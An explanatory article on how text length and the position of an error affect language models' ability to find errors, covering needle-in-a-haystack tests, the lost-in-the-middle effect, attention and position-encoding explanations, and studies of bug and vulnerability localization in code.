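# How input length and error position affect language models' ability to detect errors

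## What does it take for a model to notice an error in a long text?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People now use the models to check text as well as write it, including computer code, financial reports, scientific papers, and the long logs that other AI systems keep of their own work. In many tests, the models find a smaller share of the errors in longer texts, and where an error appears also affects whether they find it.

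Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The rule is rough because each family of models cuts text in its own way. In *Needle Threading*, Roberts et al. warn against comparing token counts directly across models, since the same count often covers quite different amounts of text.

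The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. It has to hold the instructions, the document, and any reasoning the model writes before answering. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models with windows mostly between 128,000 tokens (roughly 96,000 words, the length of a novel) and a million. A large window does not guarantee careful reading. MiniMax-Text-01, which has an advertised window of four million tokens, scored 45.00 out of 100 overall, while GPT-4o scored 49.44 with a window of 128,000.

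A critic is a model asked to find flaws in a text. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) suggests using critics on machine-written reports and the written reasoning of other models, as well as on documents by people. Experts interviewed for the paper said that verifying the tables in one kind of financial report takes four hours on average. People give long texts to a critic because they lack the time to check them, so an error the critic misses will often stay in the text. If critics miss errors more often in longer texts, an empty list of errors is less reliable for long documents, which are the ones people most want help checking.

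### Three tasks in one report

An invented 45-page annual report from a ferry company contains two errors. One is an unclosed bracket in a sentence on page 17: "The north terminal (opened in 1987 shut for repairs in May." The other is a mismatch between two pages. Page 3 gives the year's total as 48,200 passengers, but the quarterly figures in a table on page 40 (11,300, 13,900, 14,600 and 9,400) add up to 49,200.

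Suppose a user asks how many passengers the company carried that year. This is a lookup task, because the question specifies which fact the model has to find. The model can answer "48,200" from page 3 and be marked correct without noticing that the table gives a different number.

The unclosed bracket is a local error, meaning a reader can spot it from the surrounding text alone. *Bug In The Code Stack* (Lee, Sharma and Hu, 2024) builds a test from local errors in Python code, such as a missing colon, a missing comma or a bracket of the wrong type.

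The passenger total is a distributed inconsistency, an error that shows only when a reader compares separate passages. Page 3 and the table each look fine alone. Lovering and colleagues had financial experts plant errors like this in real documents, and the experts marked an average of about five stretches of text per document as the evidence needed to show the conflict. Some of the conflicts are conceptual or structural. In one labour-market report, a sentence about part-time workers refers to a table that actually lists occupations by disability status.

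### Why errors are harder to find than facts

A lookup question contains its own search terms. A question about passengers, for example, contains the word "passengers", which also appears on page 3. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps in the standard needle test, in which experimenters hide one sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of filler and ask the model about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between question and needle was 0.905 in the plain version of the test, but only 0.069 in the questions and needles written for *NOLIMA*. In one of these, the needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

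Even the Dresden question specifies what to look for, whereas "List every mistake in this report" doesn't. Nothing in that request resembles an unclosed bracket on page 17, so the model has to check every sentence against what it has learned about grammar, arithmetic or the subject. It can find a local error by checking one sentence at a time, but that doesn't work for a distributed inconsistency, because nothing on page 3 indicates that 48,200 will matter again 37 pages later.

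Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, offer a way of putting this in numbers. They sort tasks by how the amount of relevant material grows with the length of the input:

- In a needle test it stays constant. There is one needle, however much filler surrounds it.
- When the answer depends on nearly every line, it grows in proportion to the length. Twice the text means twice the work.
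- When the answer depends on pairs of lines, it grows with the square of the length. A text of *n* statements has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 statements give 499,500 pairs and 2,000 statements give 1,999,000.

Searching for local errors is like a task that requires a model to process every line of a text, since any line could contain one. Searching for inconsistencies between separate parts of the text can, at worst, require comparing every pair of lines. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, coped well with longer texts on the needle test, where a model has to find a single item. It scored 44.0 out of 100 on an every-line task with inputs of 131,000 tokens, and 0.1 on a pairs task with inputs of only 32,000 tokens.

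These scores are only suggestive for error-finding, because neither task contained any errors. The model had to sort a long list of questions by type and then count or pair up the results. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model. A proofreader's work would grow with the square of the length only in the worst case. Someone checking the ferry report would compare passenger figures with other passenger figures, not with the paragraph on terminal repairs. But this saves work only if the proofreader can work out which passages belong together, which is a good part of the job in a long document.

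Chen and colleagues' test is closer to actual proofreading. It has 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens long. Its 25 types of task include all three from the ferry report: answering a factual question from a local paragraph, checking the full text for spelling errors, and locating passages that contradict each other. They class the factual question as needing part of the text and both error tasks as needing all of it. The models they compared scored between 7.32 and 10.84 points lower on tasks that need the full text than on those that need only part.

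That gap is consistent with the argument but is only weak evidence for it, because the full-text group also includes summaries and timelines, and the scoring rules differ from task to task. Question answering on these documents was not easy either, with an average score below 55, although that category mixes simple lookups with questions that draw on several documents.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

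Suppose the ferry report contains 10 errors and a critic lists 8 suspected errors. A careful human checks the list and finds that 5 are real, each a different error.

Suppose a document contains 10 errors, and a critic makes 8 reports, 5 of which identify real errors. Recall is the share of the errors that the critic reports, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are real errors, here 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. The other 3 reports are false alarms, and 5 errors go undetected.

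A critic can easily score well on precision or recall alone. One that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but be useless, while one that reported only the unclosed bracket would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%. Many studies therefore combine the two measures in the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. In our example, F1 is about 56%. The score is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether a critic tends to miss errors or raise false alarms, so readers worried about missed errors need to see recall separately.

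Precision also depends on how common errors are. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a checker that compares statements in X-ray reports with supplied evidence. It flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and wrongly flagged 0.6% of 262 consistent ones, which works out to a precision above 99%. The items were short, and half were wrong by design. If only one item in a hundred were wrong, the same two rates would produce about 59 false alarms for every 98 errors caught, and precision would fall to about 62%. Most sentences in a long document are correct, and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

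Recall is hard to measure for a different reason. Computing it requires knowing every error in the text, and nobody does for real documents. Researchers get around this by planting errors, so they know what each one is and where it is. Lovering and colleagues planted one inconsistency per document and asked the models to list all the inconsistencies they could find. If only one answer had been allowed, a model might have reported a real error that was already in the document and received no credit. Recall is then the share of documents for which the model lists the planted inconsistency.

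Human graders have to judge the remaining items on such a list, because some are not false alarms but real errors that nobody had spotted before. The financial experts who did this for Lovering and colleagues labeled each item "real", "not an inconsistency" or "unsure". They at first agreed on only 58.8% of the items and had to discuss the rest. Whether something is a false alarm in this kind of document is partly a matter of opinion.

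Detection requires a model only to say that a text contains an error, while localisation also requires it to name the line, sentence or step where the error occurs. Lee and colleagues gave credit only when a model named both the right line number and the right type of bug. This was a sensible requirement because their prompt told the model that the code contained a bug, so simply saying that there was one would always have been correct. However, the models never saw bug-free code, so the test cannot show how often they would report a bug where there is none.

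### The length-by-depth grid

Planted errors also allow length and position to be studied separately. Researchers can measure how detection changes when the text grows and the error stays the same (the length effect), and when the same error moves to another place in a text of fixed length (the position effect).

Researchers usually show text length and error position in a grid borrowed from the needle test, which Lee and colleagues trace to a 2023 project by Greg Kamradt. One axis gives the length of the text, and the other gives the depth of the needle, from 0% at the top of the document to 100% at the bottom. The early charts in *LLM Context Length Testing* cover 15 lengths and 15 depths for GPT-4, up to 128,000 tokens, and 35 of each for Claude 2.1, up to 200,000 tokens. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a ready-made version of the test that anyone can run, varies length and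 depth in the same way.

To test error-finding, experimenters replace the needle with a planted error. The numbers in the grid below are invented. Each cell shows the percentage of 20 trials in which a model found the same unclosed bracket.

| Depth of the error | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (top) | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| 25% | 95 | 80 | 55 |
| 50% | 90 | 75 | 45 |
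| 75% | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| 100% (bottom) | 95 | 90 | 75 |

In the row for 50% depth, detection falls from 90% to 45% as the text grows from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Position also matters in the longest text, where the model finds the bracket in 80% of trials at the top and 45% in the middle. Position makes almost no difference in the shortest text, so the two effects interact, and a study that averages over depth will report a fall from 94% to 63% and miss the larger drop in the middle.

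Such grids can be misread. Depth is relative, so the 50% row puts the error after 500 tokens in the shortest text and after 8,000 in the longest. Moving along a row therefore changes the error's distance from both ends of the text as well as the total length. Cells can also be noisy. Lee and colleagues tested 30 combinations of six lengths and five depths, running each five times, so one chance success or failure moves a cell by 20 percentage points. Averages over a whole row or column are less noisy.

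Distributed inconsistencies don't fit the grid well because they have no single depth. Lovering and colleagues therefore mark a "trigger", the first point at which a reader going from top to bottom could notice the conflict. But they did not set out to vary the position of the evidence, and most of it was in the first half of the documents, so their results can't fill in a grid. The distance between the conflicting passages would also need a separate axis. If the ferry company moved its table from page 40 to page 4, the report would be just as long and the total would still be on page 3, but the two figures would be a page apart and the mismatch would probably be much easier to see.

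## What do retrieval tests show about length and position, and what causes the pattern?

Retrieval tests, such as the needle test, are lookup tasks under controlled conditions. Most explanations of why length and position matter come from these tests. Their best-known result is that models do worst when the fact they need is in the middle of the input. Later work has shown that this pattern depends a lot on the model, on the surrounding text and perhaps on how full the context window is.

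### The U-shaped curve of 2023

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with a set of short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search system picked the others for their relevance to the question, so they were easy to confuse with the right one. The researchers varied the input length by using 10, 20 or 30 passages, and the position by moving the passage with the answer.

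The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time.

| Place of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

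GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a lopsided U when plotted against the position of the passage containing the answer. The model got 88.3% right when it had only that passage, and 56.1% when it had no passages and had to rely on what it had learned in training. With 20 passages and the answer in the tenth, it scored 53.8%, slightly worse than with no passages.

The other models had much shallower curves. Claude-1.3's best and worst scores are about four points apart, and LongChat-13B's score hardly rises again when the answer is near the end of the input. "Lost in the middle" has become a general name for this effect, but only one model in this table shows it strongly.

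Adding passages lowered accuracy more when the answer was in the middle than when it came first. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window scored 61.0% when the answer was halfway through 10 passages, 54.1% halfway through 20 and 50.9% halfway through 30. When the answer came first, the score fell only from 76.9% with 10 passages to 73.4% with 30.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the U-shaped pattern arose because the models had learned that search results come in order of relevance and so gave less weight to later ones. The pattern remained when they shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. It also remained when they replaced the related passages with random Wikipedia text, although all the models scored higher. They then removed natural language altogether by giving the models a list of up to 300 pairs of random character strings and asking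 for the partner of a given string. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, while the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position.

### Does the middle dip depend on how full the window is?

Some later studies with much longer inputs found no middle dip. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers should have measured input length as a share of the model's context window, not in tokens. An input of 6,000 tokens takes up 75% of a window of 8,000 but less than 5% of a window of 128,000. The team therefore tested six open models, which anyone can download, with inputs that filled from 6% to 100% of the window.

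Each input contained a short passage at the start, in the middle or at the end of irrelevant text. In one passage, Julie is younger than Julian, and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which is stated outright. The matching reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to work out. There were 400 such pairs across four datasets.

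The drop in accuracy for information in the middle was largest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. When the input filled more of the window, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or lower, while accuracy at the end stayed high. The U-shaped pattern became a slope, with accuracy highest for information closest to the end.

Most of the position effect in reasoning seems to start with a failure to retrieve the facts. When a model failed the retrieval question, it got the paired reasoning question right 35% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. When it passed the retrieval question, it got the reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, and position mattered much less.

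The 2023 results don't fit the window-fraction account well. Twenty passages filled about 72% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and about 18% of the larger version's. On Veseli and colleagues' account, the standard version should have lost much of its advantage at the start of the input, but the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.3 points at every position. OpenAI may have sold one model with two different limits, in which case the advertised window would be a poor guide to the lengths the model had learned to handle, but this is a guess. Someone checking a long document can't rely on the halfway mark as a rule for every model.

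### Shared wording and similar text

In both of these designs, shared wording gives the model some help. *NOLIMA*, the test with the Semper Opera House and Dresden, removes most of that help. Modarressi and colleagues ran it on 13 models with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. To measure the effect of shared wording, they also asked questions that named the keyword in the needle. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 98.5% on those questions, but 56.2% and 25.9% on two kinds of question that didn't name the keyword.

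*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for smaller models on the same test. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering task, the same two models lost only about ten points over that range. So even for a single model, the effect of length depends on how much the question hints at the answer. Position seems to matter less here. Veseli and colleagues point out that *NOLIMA* found a dip in the middle at only one of its input lengths.

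The surrounding text makes a difference too. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid a school maths problem, instead of a fact, in the middle or at the end of the input and measured how often the model solved it. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without them, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition.

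The differences can be large. Xiaomi's model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, but only 8% of those placed in the middle. When the filler was unrelated prose of the same length, it scored two points higher in the middle than at the end. Length and position were the same in both tests, so the drop also depended on the filler.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in the first five models they tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, against 22% when it was at the end. Matches can occur by chance because the answers are often small whole numbers, and chance probably accounts for most of the 22%. The 76% suggests that the models were often answering a neighbouring problem.

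They also tried repeating the problem at the end while leaving the original in the middle. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within four points of the score they normally got when the problem was at the end, so the models could solve the problems. A second copy in the middle helped some models much more than others. It raised Kimi k2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 40% to 92%, but left Qwen 2.5-7B at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, even a copy at the end didn't fully restore the scores of two of the four models tested.

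This doesn't prove that distance from the end was the cause. The paper acknowledges that copying the problem to the end makes it more recent, but also makes it stand out and appear twice. It adds that the "positional sensitivity" it reports might just be interference from other questions. With 50 problems per condition, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so small gaps between scores mean little.

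Similar filler is probably more realistic for error-finding. An annual report has dozens of passenger figures, and a program has hundreds of lines that look like the faulty one. A test that hides an odd sentence in unrelated prose will tend to overstate how well a model finds errors in such text.

### How newer models do

Many newer models are much better at plain retrieval, and some now do it almost perfectly. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, added a paragraph of invented facts to Honoré de Balzac's novel cycle *La Comédie humaine*. They used ten depths and ten input lengths, up to the longest each model could take. Some questions could be answered with a fact as written, and others needed an inference. The table gives the scores at full length, averaged over depth.

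| Model | Full length (tokens) | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 48% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no position effect for stated facts. GPT-5 mini's score dropped to about 80% at the halfway point. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the old U-shaped pattern, and its score for inferences, averaged over all lengths, fell to nearly 50% in the middle. The model with the largest context window did best, so a large window didn't predict poor performance.

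The companies released all four models in 2025, and three of them are smaller, cheaper versions of larger models. The scores therefore show what was possible by then but are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

Scattering the facts through the text gave more erratic results. GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions when the facts were mostly near the ends, and none when they were clustered around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that scattered evidence is a separate problem from position, and they report a p-value of about 0.00001 for this contrast. But a position effect would produce the same contrast. The ten answers for each layout also came from a single quiz, so they aren't ten independent trials. Better evidence for a separate problem is that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20% or less on inferences even with the facts near the ends.

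Zhang and colleagues included four models from 2026, each a flagship from its company. This table shows the percentage of maths problems each model solved when the problem was at the end or in the middle of the input, with two of the filler types.

| Model | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end / middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end / middle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 / 96 | 100 / 68 |
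| GLM-5.1 | 96 / 98 | 100 / 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 / 96 | 98 / 78 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 / 68 | 100 / 44 |

Three of the four models show almost no dip when the filler is worked solutions. All four show a clear dip when the filler is unanswered problems, even though that text is an eighth as long. An unanswered problem looks like another request, and the models seem to have trouble telling which request they are meant to answer. Whatever the reason, a good result with one kind of filler is weak evidence of how a model will do with another.

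Zhang and colleagues searched the main results tables of these four releases for seven well-known families of long-context tests, including the needle test, and found none. The tables led with coding and agent tasks, in which nobody controls where the important information is. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the others may well have run needle tests privately, but a user choosing a model to check long documents can't tell from these tables where in a document the model performs poorly.

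### More text, thinner attention

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw on information from other tokens. The network computes a score for each token it could draw on, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights. If *z*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, its weight is

exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ),

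where the sum runs over all the available tokens. The weights therefore add up to 1, and every token that joins the text takes some weight from the others.

Suppose the one token that holds the answer has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the answer's weight in a text of 1,000 tokens is 148/(148 + 999), or about 13%. The table shows the weight in longer texts.

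| Tokens in the text | Weight of the answer, score 5 | Score needed to keep 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 9.6 |

Near matches also reduce the answer's weight. If 100 of the 1,000 tokens had a score of 4, the weight would fall from 12.9% to 2.3% without any change in length. This would fit the finding that similar filler harms retrieval more than unrelated prose does.

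The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how much it explains about deployed models. Real models compute many sets of attention weights in every layer, and training can teach them to give a relevant token a much higher score. The score needed, shown in the right-hand column, rises by only 2.3 points when the text becomes ten times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99% at a million tokens, so thinning doesn't have to ruin retrieval. Thinning alone also predicts an effect of length but not of position, because the answer in the example has the same weight wherever it is in the text.

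### Why early tokens have an advantage

In most language models, a restriction called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the result as a graph of one-way links, in which information from the first token can reach every other token but information from the last can't reach any earlier one.

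The advantage of early tokens builds up from layer to layer. Take a text of three tokens in which each token draws equally on everything available to it. After one layer, the third token is a mixture of one third of each. But the second token is by now half made up of the first. When the third token draws on all three again in the next layer, it therefore gets some of the first token directly and more of it by way of the second. The first token's share of the mixture is now

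1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 11/18,

or about 61%. After a third layer it is 79%, and the third token's own contribution has shrunk to 4%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens in general for a simplified transformer. As the number of layers *t* grows, the first token's share of every token's context approaches 1. For any later token *j*, the share is at most

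*C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)ᵗ,

where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks with every layer, and it shrinks faster for tokens further into the text. The meaning of the tokens doesn't enter into it. The proof works because softmax never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero, so no path back to the first token ever closes.

The simplified transformer has one set of attention weights per layer and no information about position apart from the mask. It also lacks the connections that let a token carry its earlier state past the attention step, which would make the first token come to dominate more slowly. Real models have a limited number of layers, and they do use later text, since they can answer questions about it. So the theorem establishes a pull toward early tokens, but not how strong that pull is in any particular product. The first token also usually isn't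 part of the document, because most prompts open with instructions.

Real models show some signs of this pull. Early tokens often receive very high attention weights even when they mean nothing, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, part of which can use text in both directions. On inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens, its best and worst positions were only 1.9 points apart. But the U-shaped pattern returned with longer inputs, so reading direction can't fully explain it.

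They found something similar when they compared Llama-2 models of different sizes. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), did better only when the relevant passage came late, while the 13-billion and 70-billion versions showed the full U-shaped pattern. Larger models usually have more layers, and in Wu and colleagues' theorem the early advantage grows with each layer. But larger models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison only hints that the extra layers are the cause.

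### Why nearby tokens have an advantage too

Apart from the causal mask, attention doesn't account for word order, so developers add position encodings, which change the attention scores according to where the tokens are. One simple kind subtracts a penalty from the score for each token of distance. With a penalty of 0.01, a token 100 places back loses 1 point, and its weight relative to a nearby token falls to about 37% of what it was. A token 500 places back loses 5 points, which cancels the answer's entire advantage in the softmax example.

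Many models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, instead. It rotates the two vectors that produce an attention score, each by an angle proportional to its token's position. The score then depends on the difference between the angles, which reflects the distance between the tokens. Wu and colleagues analysed both kinds of encoding and found that each tends to favour nearby tokens within a single layer. Across many layers, this tendency competes with the causal mask's bias toward tokens near the start.

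That competition could plausibly explain the U-shaped pattern. The question usually comes after the document, so the last passage benefits from being close to where the model starts its answer. The opening passage benefits from the mask, while passages in the middle benefit less from either effect.

The evidence from working models is mixed. In the 2023 test, MPT-30B-Instruct, which uses a distance penalty, did best when the answer came last, while LongChat-13B, which uses a form of RoPE, did best when it came first. The models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* comes closer to a controlled test because it changes how RoPE works within one model. On *NOLIMA*, the change raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The encoding therefore matters, but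 the modified model's score still fell by about half as the text grew.

### What training may contribute

A model may also learn from its training data that some positions matter more than others. In ordinary text, the next word depends mostly on recent words, and the opening often introduces the subject. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the middle dip is most common in short inputs because models train mostly on short texts, but they didn't test this hypothesis.

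*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tried to remove the dip through training, on the hypothesis that models get too little practice with answers that could be anywhere in the context. It trained Mistral-7B further on questions built so that the answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The paper reports that the resulting model loses much less information in the middle. This is good evidence that training can reduce the dip, but it doesn't show that the original training caused it, because practice could just as well make up for a bias that comes from the mask or the encoding.

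Later training to follow instructions isn't the main source either, although instructions often come first in that training data, which could teach a model to favour the start. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped pattern in MPT-30B both before and after this training, and the gap between the best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to about 4.

How much each of these causes contributes in deployed models is still conjecture. Wu and colleagues' proofs concern simplified networks, and although their experiments reproduced some of the biases seen in real models, they don't show how much of the dip in a commercial model comes from its mask, its encoding or its data. Developers of closed models seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to find out. The large differences between models suggest that the dip isn't an unavoidable feature of transformers, even if the tendency that produces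 it is.

### What a retrieval question gives away

All these tests tell the model what to find or solve, and the experiment with random strings shows how much this can help. Liu and colleagues normally put the question after the data. Because of the causal mask, the model then processed the whole list without any information about which string it would need. When they put the question both before and after the data, the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy with 300 pairs rose from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer takes more than an exact match.

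A user who wants a document checked can also put the request first, but "find the errors" gives the model no string to match. The *NOLIMA* results suggest that models rely on wording shared between the question and the text to do well on long retrieval tests. If so, a high needle score doesn't show that a model would notice an unclosed bracket that no question mentions.

Models can find the relevant facts and still fail to combine them. *NeedleChain* (2025) compared a plain needle test with one in which the model has to combine every statement in the input. Five models, including GPT-4o, were nearly perfect on the plain test. On the second test, accuracy started to fall above 10 statements and was low or unstable by 50, when the input was still only about 500 tokens long. Finding an inconsistency spread across a text also requires combining statements. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance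 Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length can also hurt performance by itself.

Instructions to be cautious further complicate the comparison. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili repeated their test with a prompt that told models not to make anything up and to say when the answer wasn't in the text. At full length, GPT-5 mini's score for stated facts fell from 89% to 72%, because it more often declined to give facts that were there. People who use critics often ask them to report only errors they are sure of, because false alarms waste time. If critics react the same way, that request would reduce recall most in long documents. Retrieval tests can't measure this, so researchers have to plant errors, and computer code is convenient for that because a bug is usually on a definite line.

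## How does bug finding change with the length of the code and the place of the bug?

Two studies have varied both the length of the code and the place of the bug. In both, models found fewer bugs in longer code. Detection dipped near the middle of the input in one study, as in the U-shaped retrieval curve, but declined towards the end in the other.

### Syntax errors in stacked Python code

For Bug In The Code Stack (2024), Lee and colleagues removed every Python sample that already contained a syntax error, then stacked short, unrelated samples into inputs of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. They planted one error in each input, at one of five depths. The error was a missing colon, parenthesis, quotation mark or comma, a mismatched quotation mark or bracket, or a reserved Python word used as a variable name.

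They tested 11 models. The table gives the percentage of errors that six of them located and named correctly, averaged over depth.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 79 | 78 | 74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 | 78 | 70 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 79 | 61 | 46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84 | 67 | 23 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 50 | 43 | 46 |
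| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54 | 43 | 13 | 6 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were about equally good on short code, but at 16,000 tokens GPT-4o found four times as many errors. The size of the context window doesn't explain the difference, because Claude 3 Opus had the larger window, at 200,000 tokens, and the longest input filled only 8% of it.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Five runs at each of five depths would give 25 trials per score, so a score near 80% would be uncertain by about 16 points either way. GPT-4o's fall from 82% to 74% is small enough to be chance, but Claude 3 Opus's fall of 66 points is too large. The number of runs is slightly unclear, because GPT-4o's full results include a score of 91%, which 25 trials can't produce.

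The type of error mattered as much as the length. GPT-4o found 93% of missing colons but only 18% of missing quotation marks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 96% and 5%. This is possibly because a model had to give the right type as well as the right line, and "missing quotation" is easy to confuse with "mismatched quotation". Since the researchers drew the error types at random, some lengths may have had more of the hard types than others.

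Many of the models did better when the error was near the top or bottom of the stack than when it was near the centre. This dip near the centre is harder to dismiss because it appears in many models' grids, whereas a dip in a single noisy grid could easily be due to chance.

The test includes no bug-free code, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The prompt also told models to reply with just a line number and an error type, so models that reason in writing before they answer might do better. Finding these errors doesn't require a language model, since a parser, the program that reads code before it runs, detects all seven kinds almost instantly. The test is still useful for isolating the effect of length, because the samples are unrelated and extra code doesn't make any single error harder to understand.

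### Real vulnerabilities

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, used errors that parsers don't catch. They collected 794 files with real security vulnerabilities from a public catalogue, along with the version of each file after its developers had fixed it. The files contain three kinds of flaw:

- In path traversal (105 files), an attacker supplies a file name that leads the program outside the folder it should stay in.
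- In SQL injection (146 files), text typed by a user becomes part of a database command.
- In cross-site scripting (543 files), a web page displays text from a user without cleaning it, so an attacker's code can run in another visitor's browser.

The researchers named one kind of flaw in the prompt and asked the model whether any line might contain it. The model had to give a short explanation, copy out the faulty line, and answer yes or no. The researchers counted a success if the developers had changed the copied line in their fix. This rule is practical but imperfect, since developers sometimes fix a dangerous line by changing a different one.

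The six models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, did poorly overall. Recall was 35–60% for path traversal, 32–51% for SQL injection, and 18–31% for cross-site scripting. Precision never rose above 39%, even though half of the files were vulnerable. The test was hard because the fixed files differ from the vulnerable ones by only a few lines.

To measure the effects of size and position, Sovrano and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the results from the vulnerable files. If *p* is the chance that a model finds the vulnerability, the regression fits

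ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*,

where *x* is either the size of the file or the number of characters before the vulnerability. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A negative *b* means that every additional character lowers the odds by the same proportion. As an invented example, suppose that each extra 1,000 characters multiplies the odds by 0.9. A vulnerability at the top of the file that the model finds 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. If it were 10,000 characters further down, the odds would be about 0.52, and the model would find it 34% of the time.

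The effects of size and position were negative and statistically significant for all three kinds of flaw. But size and position are correlated in real files, because a vulnerability 20,000 characters from the top can only be in a large file. Large files may also contain more complicated vulnerabilities. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers had to move the same vulnerability to different places.

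### Moving one vulnerability through a file

They chose 15 vulnerabilities, five of each kind, and built versions of each file in these steps:

1. They found the main vulnerable line. If the function around it was shorter than 500 characters, they took the whole function. Otherwise they took a few lines on either side and rewrote them as a new function of about 500 characters.
2. They chose a target file size of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 25,000 characters. For each size they made one version with the vulnerable function at the top, one with it 500 characters down, one with it 1,000 characters down, and so on to the end.
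3. They filled the space before and after it with other functions from the same file or the same project. A packing algorithm chose functions whose combined length came close to filling each gap, with a tolerance of about 200 characters.

The four sizes give 8, 16, 32 and 50 positions, 106 in total, which makes 530 files for each kind of flaw. Every model checked every file five times.

The odds of detection again fell with file size and with distance from the top of the file, more steeply with distance. In the largest files, the best models found vulnerabilities mainly near the beginning. Detection did not improve again near the end of the file, so Sovrano and colleagues called the pattern "lost in the end".

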